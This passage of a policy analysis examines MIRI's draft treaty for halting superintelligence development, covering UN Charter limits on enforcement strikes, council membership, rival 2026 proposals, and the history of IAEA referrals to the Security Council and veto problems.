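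MIRI concedes that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and less external than an invading army. Governments in a wartime alliance can all see who the enemy is, but the founding members of this alliance are also the countries most likely to build the superintelligence it is meant to prevent.

### The Charter would still apply

An agency can stay outside the UN, but nearly all its members would belong to the UN and be bound by its Charter. Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, describes self-defence under Article 51 as the only justification for using armed force without the Security Council's approval.

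Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not prohibit most of what a coalition would do. States can deny visas, restrict trade and refuse to export chips without using force, although some of these measures might conflict with their trade agreements. Bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force. Cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips may also count as force, depending on how much damage they do and where they take place.

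Article 2(4) also covers threats, so it affects the drafts' deterrence strategy. A government may warn that it will defend itself lawfully, but it may not threaten an attack that would be illegal to carry out. The coalition could therefore lawfully issue the warnings MIRI wants only if the strikes themselves would be lawful.

#### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article XII of both drafts relies on Article 51 of the Charter, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strict reading, a state must wait until an attack has at least begun. Some governments and scholars think customary law also allows a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. They usually rely on a test from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces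 destroyed in 1837. The test requires a need for self-defence so immediate that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate.

Even this broader reading fits a training run badly. The company may only want a better product, and its government may have no hostile intentions. The harm would come from a system that does not exist yet and that nobody intends to use as a weapon. If the run still had months to go, other governments would have time to deliberate.

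Both of MIRI's drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to build it. These provisions would help the parties agree on what counts as a violation. But a state that never signed has not accepted the presumption and could fairly reply that it was training a large model, as companies had done for years.

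The argument for stretching Article 51 is that requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense only if the victim can wait until the last moment and still defend itself. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, the victim may not be able to, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies and it may pass unnoticed. The argument is serious, but it depends on a disputed scientific judgement. A rule that let each government act on its own estimate of the danger would also give governments a pretext for destroying a rival's computing industry. The drafts forbid using protective actions as a pretext for territorial gain, regime change, resource extraction or wider military aims, but the acting state would be the first to judge its own motives.

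The American strike on Iran in June 2025, which the book's website cites as a precedent for this kind of enforcement, shows that it has happened before but not that it is lawful. Kushwaha and Jaiswal (2026), in *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51*, call such strikes a very controversial topic in international law. Several of the other precedents that Scher and colleagues give for protective actions come from the Security Council, including its sanctions on Iran and its creation of UNSCOM. These are better evidence of what states can do with the Council's backing than of what they may do without it.

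Article 51 also does not let the coalition avoid the Security Council altogether. A state that acts in self-defence must report it to the Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. Article XII of the drafts requires the acting state to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The drafts do not require the state to send that statement to the Council, though they easily could.

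#### What a halt treaty cannot override

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over other treaties, so a halt treaty cannot authorize force that Article 2(4) forbids. Article XII therefore cannot permit a strike that Article 51 does not, and it adds little legal authority for a strike that Article 51 already permits.

Article XII may still be useful between the parties, who promise not to treat measured protective actions as aggression and not to retaliate. This could reduce the risk that a strike leads to war. The legal weight of the promise is uncertain, since many lawyers hold that states cannot sign away the ban on aggression. Its practical weight is also uncertain, because a government whose data centre had just been hit would decide for itself whether the strike was "measured". If that government were American or Chinese, it would also have nuclear weapons.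 Dean Acheson's objection to the Baruch Plan, that no voting rule can remove the danger of punishing a great power, applies here too.

The Security Council could also, in principle, order the coalition's members to lift their sanctions or leave a country alone, and Article 103 would require them to obey the Council rather than the halt treaty. If the United States and China led the coalition, either could veto such an order, but smaller countries acting without a permanent member would have no such protection.

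### States without a seat

Suppose a French laboratory wanted to train a modest medical model, using a little more computation than 16 H100s can perform in a week. Under the November agreement, the laboratory would have to hand over its code and data and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, unless it had a special exemption. France would start with no veto or permanent seat under that agreement, although it has a veto in the Security Council and a permanent seat in the book treaty's council.

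A country with less influence would be even worse off. The two council members could amend the agreement for everyone, since amendments take effect when the council reaches consensus. Other parties may suggest changes, but the council is "not obligated to adopt them". A party that disliked an amendment could withdraw, but only after giving up or disabling all its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards.

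Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects who has power over AI today. They deliberately leave its final membership to negotiation and expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage" might join. The Netherlands and South Korea could make a good case on the strength of their chip industries, but Kenya or Peru could not. The council members would also pay the whole regular budget, so other states would at least not have to fund a body they did not control.

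MIRI's follow-up post proposes more incentives for outside countries to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and poorer countries would get technical assistance and help with their costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and might face import bans on their AI services. These incentives do not address the complaint that two countries would make the rules.

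The book treaty's annual conference and ten elected council seats answer the complaint better. But the treaty would let other countries outvote the United States and China on inspections of American and Chinese data centres, and neither seems likely to accept that. A halt treaty would probably have to give those two powers more protection than the book treaty does, while still giving other countries more say than the November agreement does.

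On the forum LessWrong, eva b proposed a coalition of middle powers that would use trade restrictions and other means to deter all countries, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The coalition could use the technical rules in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's agreement without the two-country council in Article III. This would give middle powers a say, but they would be trying to coerce countries with much larger economies, and the Security Council could not help them against a permanent member.

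In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the research organization Forethought weighs a similar choice for a project to build advanced AI. It considers a coalition more feasible than a UN-led project and less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China. MIRI's agreement would include China from the start, but it would still be less legitimate than a UN-led one.

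### Revisions and criticism in 2026

MIRI has moved further towards a two-country body. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues described the United States and China as the council's initial members. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI wrote that the council would consist of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately". The summary also presents the agreement as a way to avert war, because it gives frightened governments alternatives to attacking each other, such as inspections and a procedure for disputes. Scher and colleagues kept the same council in a conference version of the proposal published in July 2026.

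Other proposals from 2026 would change who joins or how enforcement works. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, a broader group than MIRI's founding pair but not a universal one. It would include the Netherlands and every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. The paper contrasts agreements that rely on sanctions or the Security Council with a more favourable design, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. It assumes that signatories will not have these keys.

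Keys of this kind would be the best way to enforce a halt outside the UN, if engineers could make them reliable. Scher and colleagues mention several options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and moving important facilities to third countries that could confiscate them. A country that had agreed to a switch in advance could hardly call its use an armed attack, so the parties would have much less need for a broad reading of Article 51. They also wouldn't need to win a vote before using it. The obvious danger is that a government could use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

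The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, made this idea part of a rival proposal called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release in July. Plan A would slow the development of superintelligence, delaying it until 2040, whereas MIRI would prohibit it for as long as necessary. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would begin with the United States and China and have no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify what those companies were doing. If the deal broke down, rival governments could destroy the computing capacity built since it began, because the data centres would have kill switches or be located in third countries.

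Two objections to Plan A also bear on MIRI's agreement. *AI 2040*, a critique from July 2026, argues that the plan explains how governments would monitor computing but has no procedures for making decisions. MIRI's agreement has such procedures, but they require consensus, so they provide no way to decide when the two countries disagree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that outside evaluators may supply technical knowledge but cannot create legal authority, legitimacy or enforcement capacity. A tie to the UN would help with legitimacy but would do less for enforcement against a permanent member.

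The two governments might also not agree to this. In a June 2026 piece for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has institutions that combine the ability to test models with authority over national security and access to top leaders. Before a two-member council could supervise the world, each government would have to build a domestic institution that could carry out the council's decisions.

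*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper, models restraint between two countries and concludes that an agreement holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. On this view, a halt between the United States and China would depend less on who has the right to punish a violation than on how early each country could detect one. That supports MIRI's decision to give both countries the inspectors' data directly. It also means that if training became fast enough or easy enough to hide, the agreement could fail before any council, inside or outside the UN, had time to meet.

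## What happened when the IAEA reported states to the Security Council

In July 1991, more than 33 years after the 1957 agreement came into force, the IAEA's Board of Governors first reported a state to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. By December 2026 it had reported six states, two of them twice. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, reviewed the cases up to 2020 in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

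States were breaking the rules well before 1991. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared reactors. In 1985 Romania secretly experimented with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. The agency did not know about either at the time, because its inspectors mainly checked the material that states had declared. UNIDIR points out that finding a hidden plant usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency lacks.

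### Iraq

In Iraq's case, the Security Council acted before the Board had made any finding. In Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991 after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to end its nuclear weapons work. It also directly asked the IAEA's Director General to carry out inspections and remove or destroy what they uncovered.

The first inspections, in May and June, raised enough problems that Iraq amended its declaration. On 18 July, 106 days after the Council's order, the Board found Iraq in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. The Council responded 28 days later, on 15 August, with Resolution 707, which condemned the breach the Board had found and ordered Iraq to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Despite Iraq's obstruction, the inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme.

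The Council did not respond as quickly to any later report. But its quick response here is only weak evidence that a report makes the Council act, because it had already imposed sanctions on Iraq and sent in inspectors. It would very probably have tightened its demands after seeing what the inspectors found, whatever the IAEA's Board decided.

### Romania and Libya

Romania and Libya both reported their own violations. In May 1992 Romania's post-communist government told the IAEA about the 1985 experiments and asked for a special inspection. The Director General reported the breach to the Board in June. The Board adopted no resolution, but its chair took note of non-compliance "by the former regime", and the Board asked the Director General to inform the Security Council and the General Assembly "for information purposes". The Council did not act, and did not need to. By 2004 the agency was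 satisfied that all of Romania's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

On 19 December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its banned weapons programmes. It then told the IAEA that it had been working on uranium enrichment for more than a decade. On 10 March 2004 the IAEA's Board found Libya in non-compliance, by consensus, and reported it to the Security Council for information only. In April the Council's president issued a statement welcoming Libya's decision to give up the programmes. Libya shipped most of its undeclared enrichment equipment to the United States, and in 2008 the Board returned the country to routine inspections.

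The reports contributed little to the good outcomes in these two cases, because both governments had already decided to stop. But they show that the Board can use a referral to close a case as well as to escalate one. This might help a halt agency if a new government wanted to disclose an illegal AI project it had inherited, because the agency could record the violation without exposing the government to punishment.

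### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not conclude its safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors found that the account of plutonium separation in its first declaration did not match their own measurements. North Korea failed to explain the discrepancies that autumn and refused a special inspection. In February 1993 the Board declared access "essential and urgent", which obliged North Korea to grant it. North Korea announced instead that it would leave the treaty.

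On 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against. Forty days later the Council adopted Resolution 825, with China abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but contained no penalty or binding order.

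North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, during talks with the United States. The following spring it unloaded the fuel from its small reactor without letting inspectors apply their usual checks, which could have helped show how much plutonium it had made. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its graphite reactors and related plants under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The freeze lasted about eight years. The Council had not imposed it, though the American threat in mid-1994 to seek UN sanctions may have helped bring it about.

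The arrangement collapsed after October 2002, when the United States confronted North Korea with evidence that it was also enriching uranium. At the end of the year North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, effective January 2003. On 12 February the Board found it "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council again. Thirty-one states voted in favour, none voted against, and Russia and Cuba abstained. The Council discussed the matter in April and took no action. Diplomacy moved to six-government talks later that year.

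On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. Five days later, more than thirteen years after the first report, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and demanded that North Korea accept safeguards again. North Korea shut down its main reactor in 2007 under a deal reached in the six-party talks, but expelled the inspectors in April 2009, and they had not returned when UNIDIR published its study. By 2017 North Korea had carried out five more nuclear tests.

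### Iran's first report

Iran's first case began with public reports of undeclared nuclear facilities, which the IAEA raised with the Iranian government in September 2002. A year later the Board expressed "grave concern" and gave Iran until the end of October 2003 to co-operate. In October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. The Board made no finding while Iran's talks with the three countries continued.

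The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with twelve abstentions, including those of Russia and China, but put off reporting it to the Security Council. On 4 February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran by 27 votes to 3, with five abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour.

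This time the Council acted. On 31 July 2006 it passed Resolution 1696, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council imposed its first sanctions. It had imposed three more rounds by June 2010.

Iran responded to the Board's report by ending the broader inspections it had been allowing voluntarily. Its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, grew from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013. It then negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal, under which it accepted limits on its programme and much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to breach the limits the next year.

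In 2009 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, a panel sponsored by Australia and Japan, criticised the Board's slowness over Iran, arguing that a delay "of nearly three years" had put the agency's credibility at risk. It wanted the IAEA to confine itself to technical judgements and leave political ones to the Security Council. An article published by the Arms Control Association defends the Board on the grounds that the Statute requires it to judge more than the technical facts. The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended its enrichment for much of that time. The contrast with Libya is still awkward, since the Board took less than three months to find against Libya, which had confessed, and three years to find against Iran, which was still arguing its case. Goldschmidt, who compared how the Board handled Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt, found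 its actions inconsistent and feared that they would set bad precedents.

### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The following June, the Director General told the Board the agency had received information that the building had been a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited the site that month and found particles of processed natural uranium. If the building was a reactor, Syria should have told the agency about it as soon as it planned to build one.

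The Board could not agree on a response, and Syria stopped answering the agency's questions. In June 2011 the Director General reported that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against.

The Security Council heard a closed briefing in July 2011 but issued no resolution or statement. In October, Syria offered conditional access to the bombed site but would not discuss the other places the agency wanted to visit. The matter remained unresolved for over a decade. In 2025, after Syria's government had been overthrown, the new government agreed to open the remaining sites.

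The Council's one reasonable excuse for inaction was that Israel had destroyed the reactor almost four years before the report, so Russia and China could argue that it was no longer a threat. But the agency still did not know whether Syria had other undeclared material, and the Council did not press Syria to help the agency find out.

### Iran's second report

The second Iranian case concerned traces of uranium that inspectors found at places Iran had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions urging Iran to co-operate, and the IAEA listed all five when the Board adopted a sixth. On 31 May 2025 the agency completed a broader account of the evidence. Kayhan Life's *Atomic Watchdog Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-proliferation Obligations* reports that the agency concluded three of four suspect locations were part of an "undeclared structured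 nuclear program" that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Iran announced almost at once that it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. By the end of the month Iran had suspended its co-operation with the agency.

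#### Fifteen months of deferral

The Board took another fifteen months to send its report. It deferred the report in June 2025 to give Iran time, then again in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, according to the statement Britain, France, Germany and the United States made when they introduced the resolution that ended the delay (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). In June 2026 the Board promised only to "stand ready to take further action" (IAEA, 2026).

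None of this improved Iran's co-operation. When the Board demanded full compliance in November 2025, Iran cancelled an arrangement for bringing inspectors back to the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. More nuclear facilities came under attack in a new war that began in February 2026. In the three months before the September 2026 meeting, Iran did not let inspectors into any nuclear facility.

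On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. It was the Board's first such report on Iran in twenty years, according to Murphy (2026). The Director General was to send the Council the new resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

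Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry blamed the non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the Board made the day before the first attack and which concerned much older activities. They more plausibly explain why inspectors lost access. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But Iran also never let inspectors into a plant at Isfahan that it had declared.

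#### The Council's response

The Council's sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010 had come back into force in September 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 deal, but its members disagreed about whether they were still valid. The day after the Board's vote, China and Russia again rejected the legitimacy of the committee that is supposed to oversee the sanctions. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described this as blocking the committee's work. On 17 September, the two countries vetoed an extension for the committee's panel of experts, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

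On 27 October the Council met to discuss the report itself. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, asked Iran for immediate access to its facilities and material. Observers considered the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia could veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran did not change course after the referral. On 13 November the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Six days later the four governments that had sponsored the referral returned to the Board and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors still had no access to the facilities bombed in June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections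 resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

### How long each step took

The table includes only Council measures adopted under Chapter VII and aimed at the nuclear programme. "First evidence" is the date the agency first had specific grounds for suspicion, which is approximate for most cases.

| Case | First evidence | Board finding (time since evidence) | Decision to report (time since finding) | First Chapter VII measure after the report |
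|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | May–June 1991 | 18 July 1991 (1–2 months) | Same day | 15 August 1991 (28 days) |
| Romania | May 1992 | No resolution; chair noted the breach in June 1992 (about 1 month) | Same meeting, for information | None |
| North Korea, first report | Autumn 1992 | 1 April 1993 (about 6 months) | Same day | 14 October 2006 (13½ years) |
| North Korea, second report | October 2002 | 12 February 2003 (4 months) | Same day | 14 October 2006 (3 years 8 months) |
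| Libya | December 2003 | 10 March 2004 (under 3 months) | Same day, for information | None |
| Iran, first report | September 2002 | 24 September 2005 (3 years) | 4 February 2006 (133 days) | 31 July 2006 (177 days) |
| Syria | June 2008 | 9 June 2011 (3 years) | Same day | None |
| Iran, second report | By mid-2019 | 12 June 2025 (about 6 years) | 9 September 2026 (454 days) | None by early December 2026 |

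Apart from Iraq, where the Council was already involved, the Council's quickest binding response to an IAEA report took 177 days. That was fast enough for Iran in 2006, because it was years away from being able to make a bomb, but it would be far too slow for an AI training run. If a state hid 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. In 177 days they would perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixty times the ceiling.

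Most of the delay, however, came before the cases reached the Security Council. In Syria's case and both of Iran's, the Board took three years or more to make a finding. The IAEA spent some of that time investigating and the rest giving the state another chance. A halt agency's treaty could shorten this stage by setting deadlines, as MIRI's draft does by giving a suspected state five days to answer, but it could not set deadlines for the Security Council.

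### Which reports led to action

Three of the six states faced binding Council measures after a report, but the report seems to have prompted those measures only for Iran in 2006. After that report, the Council issued an order, and it imposed sanctions when Iran disobeyed. Iraq was already under Council orders when it was reported. The Council sanctioned North Korea because of a bomb test, having imposed no sanctions after two earlier reports.

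Even Iran's case departed from the process envisaged in the Statute, since the Board spent months deciding whether to report what it had found. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, concluded from all the cases up to then that none had followed the Statute's straightforward path and that all had caused political controversy. He doubted that clearer definitions would help much, and wanted the agency to keep its flexibility.

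Russia's and China's votes on the Board were a fairly good guide to what the Council would do. Both supported the report on Iran in 2006, and the Council acted within six months. Both opposed the reports on Syria in 2011 and on Iran in 2026, and the Council adopted nothing in response to either. China opposed the first report on North Korea and then abstained in the Council on a resolution that imposed no penalties. The exception is the second report on North Korea, which China supported and Russia did not oppose, but the Council did nothing until the bomb test. A permanent member may agree that a state has broken the rules and still prefer to deal with it in another way.

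The permanent members' interests also shaped the measures the Council did adopt. Russia was building a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr when the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, and the resolution exempted equipment for reactors of that type. Russia could therefore vote to sanction Iran over its enrichment programme without giving up the Bushehr contract. A permanent member might likewise accept sanctions on a friendly state that a halt agency had reported for an illegal training cluster, provided it could go on selling that state other computer equipment.

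In each case the Council had more to consider than the agency's findings. North Korea's neighbours had good reason to fear a war or a collapse if the Council pushed too hard. Syria's reactor had already been destroyed. In Iran's second case the United States, one of the report's four sponsors, had joined Israel in bombing the country, which made it easier for Russia and China to dismiss the report as one side's move in a war. But the permanent members decided how much these considerations should count, and the agency could not force a decision with its evidence.

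### What so few cases cannot show

Eight reports on six states are too few to tell which factors led the Council to act. When it acted against Iran in 2006, Russia and China had agreed to it, Iran had just restarted enrichment, and the agency's evidence was strong. Any of these may have been the reason. None of the reports concerned a permanent member, so there is no direct evidence of how the Council would respond to a report on the United States or China.

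The record is even less informative about deterrence, because it includes only states that broke the rules, not those that held back for fear of being reported. UNIDIR notes that none of the states with known breaches had an Additional Protocol in force at the time. This voluntary agreement gives inspectors wider access. Perhaps the extra access discourages cheating, or perhaps states that plan to cheat do not sign.

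Iran's behaviour between 2003 and 2006 is the best evidence that the threat of a report can influence a state. Iran suspended enrichment when the Board was threatening to report it, and resumed enrichment as the Board was about to do so. After the report, Iran had less to lose and reduced its co-operation, so the threat seems to have restrained it more than the report did.

The same threat failed in 2025 and 2026. The Board held back its report for fifteen months, and Iran gave inspectors less access at the end than at the beginning. By then Iran had little more to fear from a report. UN sanctions had already returned, Russia and China openly sided with Iran, and Iran had suffered air strikes worse than anything the Council was likely to order. The prospect of a report probably deters a state only if the state believes the Council might act on it.

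Libya's decision to give up its nuclear programme is harder to interpret. It came two months after Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, but also nine months after the invasion of Iraq and after years of sanctions. Nobody can say how much the prospect of being reported to the Security Council contributed, if at all.

### The value of a public finding

Supporters of the procedure reply that a report can be useful even if the Council does nothing. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called the 2026 report on Iran a step that the Statute required and "crucial to uphold the Board's credibility". The four sponsors argued that it would show other states that safeguards obligations "are not optional". If the Board had kept ignoring its own duty to report, it would have had a harder time insisting that Iran meet its obligations.

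A public finding by an independent agency also gives individual governments grounds for sanctions of their own. In January 2012 the European Union decided to ban imports of Iranian oil, citing concerns that an IAEA report had raised two months earlier. The ban and American measures against banks and oil buyers together cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. This hurt Iran much more than the Council's sanctions had, and probably helped persuade it to accept the 2015 deal. In September 2026, with the Council's sanctions committee blocked, the American envoy said the United States would look to its partners for ways to strengthen the sanctions, as Kossaify reported.

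This reply is strong where a few like-minded governments control something the violator needs. That would often be true under a halt, because few countries make advanced chips. The reply is weaker when the violator is the United States or China, which could retaliate against anyone who sanctioned them.

Governments can also use a public finding to justify force. Israel attacked Iran one day after the Board's finding in June 2025. The finding may not have caused the attack, since UN Geneva's account of the vote mentioned rumours of an imminent Israeli strike. But an agency will have trouble persuading states to let its inspectors in if an air strike might soon follow its findings.

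The oil ban is also uncertain evidence for tying a halt agency to the UN. The European Union relied on an ordinary report by the Director General, which the Board had not sent to the Security Council as a new finding of non-compliance. The UN played a part, because earlier Council resolutions had made it easier for governments to go further. But a halt agency without a UN connection could also publish its evidence, and a government that controlled the supply of chips could act on it the same day.

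## What happens when the violator or its ally holds a veto

The IAEA has never reported a state that could veto the Security Council's response. A halt agency might have to report one in its first year, because the two countries furthest ahead in AI are permanent members of the Council. People who want the agency outside the UN consider this the decisive objection to copying the 1957 agreement. People who favour a UN tie answer that a country powerful enough to have a veto could also defy any other institution.

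### The duty to abstain

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute "shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI, which lets the Council investigate disputes and recommend ways to settle them. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, so a permanent member should abstain from a vote on recommending that it negotiate but may veto an order to stop what it is doing. In 1945, the governments that sponsored the Charter defended the veto by arguing that a permanent member could not be expected to act on such a serious matter after a decision it had opposed.

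Even under Chapter VI, the rule has almost disappeared. Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council, counted only six members that had ever abstained on this basis, the last of them Argentina in 1960. When Russia vetoed a Chapter VI resolution on Ukraine in 2014, no member brought up the rule, according to the organization's *In Hindsight* (2014).

One reason is that the Council never settled who decides whether a dispute exists. In 1946, during a complaint by Syria and Lebanon against France and Britain, some members wanted to treat that decision as procedural, so that a permanent member could not escape the duty to abstain by vetoing the finding that there was a dispute. The Council declined to vote on the point, according to the United Nations' record of early practice under Article 27. In 1951 Egypt argued that five Council members were parties to a dispute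 over shipping in the Suez Canal, because they had made the same complaint against Egypt as Israel had. The five answered that the Council could not function if every member with an interest had to abstain, and all of them voted. This problem would be extreme in a dispute over superintelligence, since every country would have an interest in the outcome.

The closest precedent for a complaint against a permanent member under an arms control treaty comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets its parties take suspected breaches to the Council. Some lawyers argue that a decision to investigate such a complaint normally falls under Chapter VI, which would require parties to the dispute to abstain from voting. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Russia voted for its own proposal and the United States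 voted against it, though both were plainly parties to the dispute. Only China joined Russia, so the proposal would have failed even if both parties had abstained.

Kato (2025) notes in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has revived interest in the duty to abstain. If the Council applied this duty strictly, it could send investigators to a suspected AI cluster over the host's objection, but it still could not order the host to shut the cluster down.

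### Whom nuclear safeguards cover

The IAEA is unlikely to report a permanent member, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require any of the five to accept safeguards. Each has voluntarily offered the agency a list of civilian facilities, from which the agency selects a few to inspect. The state may leave military work off the list and remove facilities later. A secret plutonium plant in Russia or the United States would not violate these agreements, so the agency would have no breach to report.

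A halt would have to make inspection of the largest clusters in the United States and China mandatory. If the two countries could place these clusters under inspection or withdraw them as they pleased, the halt would exempt the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

### A violation by the United States, step by step

Suppose the United States has joined a halt treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the halt agency has copied the IAEA's procedure and its 1957 agreement. An American company has declared that its cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips runs existing models for customers, but it secretly uses the cluster to train a new one. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips pass the limit in about 35 hours and reach almost 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a week. Two weeks later, inspectors notice the pattern of training in the power and network records. The example would work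 just as well with China.

The inspectors report to the Director General, who must pass their report to the board. No country has a veto there, so the United States can lobby and delay but cannot block a finding on its own. If a majority finds the United States in non-compliance and calls on it to remedy the breach "forthwith", the breach would be harder to remedy than in a nuclear case. A state can return diverted plutonium to safeguards and let inspectors weigh it, but the company may have copied its model, and inspectors could not easily confirm that it had deleted every copy.

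The board then reports the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as Article III of the IAEA's agreement requires. The United States cannot keep it off the Council's agenda, because that is a procedural question decided by any nine votes. In March 2026 Russia forced a vote on whether the Council could hold a briefing on the Iran sanctions, and the Council went ahead by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council could also invite the agency's head to present the evidence, and the United States would have to answer it in public or refuse to.

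Another member might then propose a Chapter VI resolution recommending that the United States admit more inspectors. The United States ought to abstain but would probably vote no, denying that there was a dispute. The last step would be a Chapter VII resolution declaring the training run a threat to the peace and ordering the government to stop it. The resolution would fail if the United States voted against it, even if the other fourteen members voted for it. Its sponsors would probably count the votes beforehand and never propose it.

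A veto would end the process set out in the 1957 agreement. The agency would have carried out all its duties by then, and the agreement names no other body with the power to give a binding order.

A permanent member can protect an ally in the same way, and it can act before the matter reaches the Council. On the day the IAEA's board voted to report Iran in September 2026, China and Russia joined Iran in stating that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association.

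### What the General Assembly could do

The agency also reports violations to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 1950 the Assembly found a way to take over security questions blocked in the Security Council, through a resolution known as "Uniting for Peace". The Soviet delegate had boycotted the Council since January over who should represent China, so he was absent in June when the Council called on states to help defend South Korea. He returned in August and could veto any further action. The Assembly adopted the resolution in November.

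Under this resolution, the Assembly can consider a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression if disagreement among the permanent members has kept the Council from acting. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, but it can recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An illegal training run would at most be a threat to the peace, so the Assembly could recommend sanctions but not armed force.

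The General Assembly can only recommend action against a violator. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that only the Security Council can require enforcement by coercive action. If a country stopped selling chips to the United States on the Assembly's recommendation and broke a trade agreement by doing so, it could not rely on Article 103 of the Charter, which gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties.

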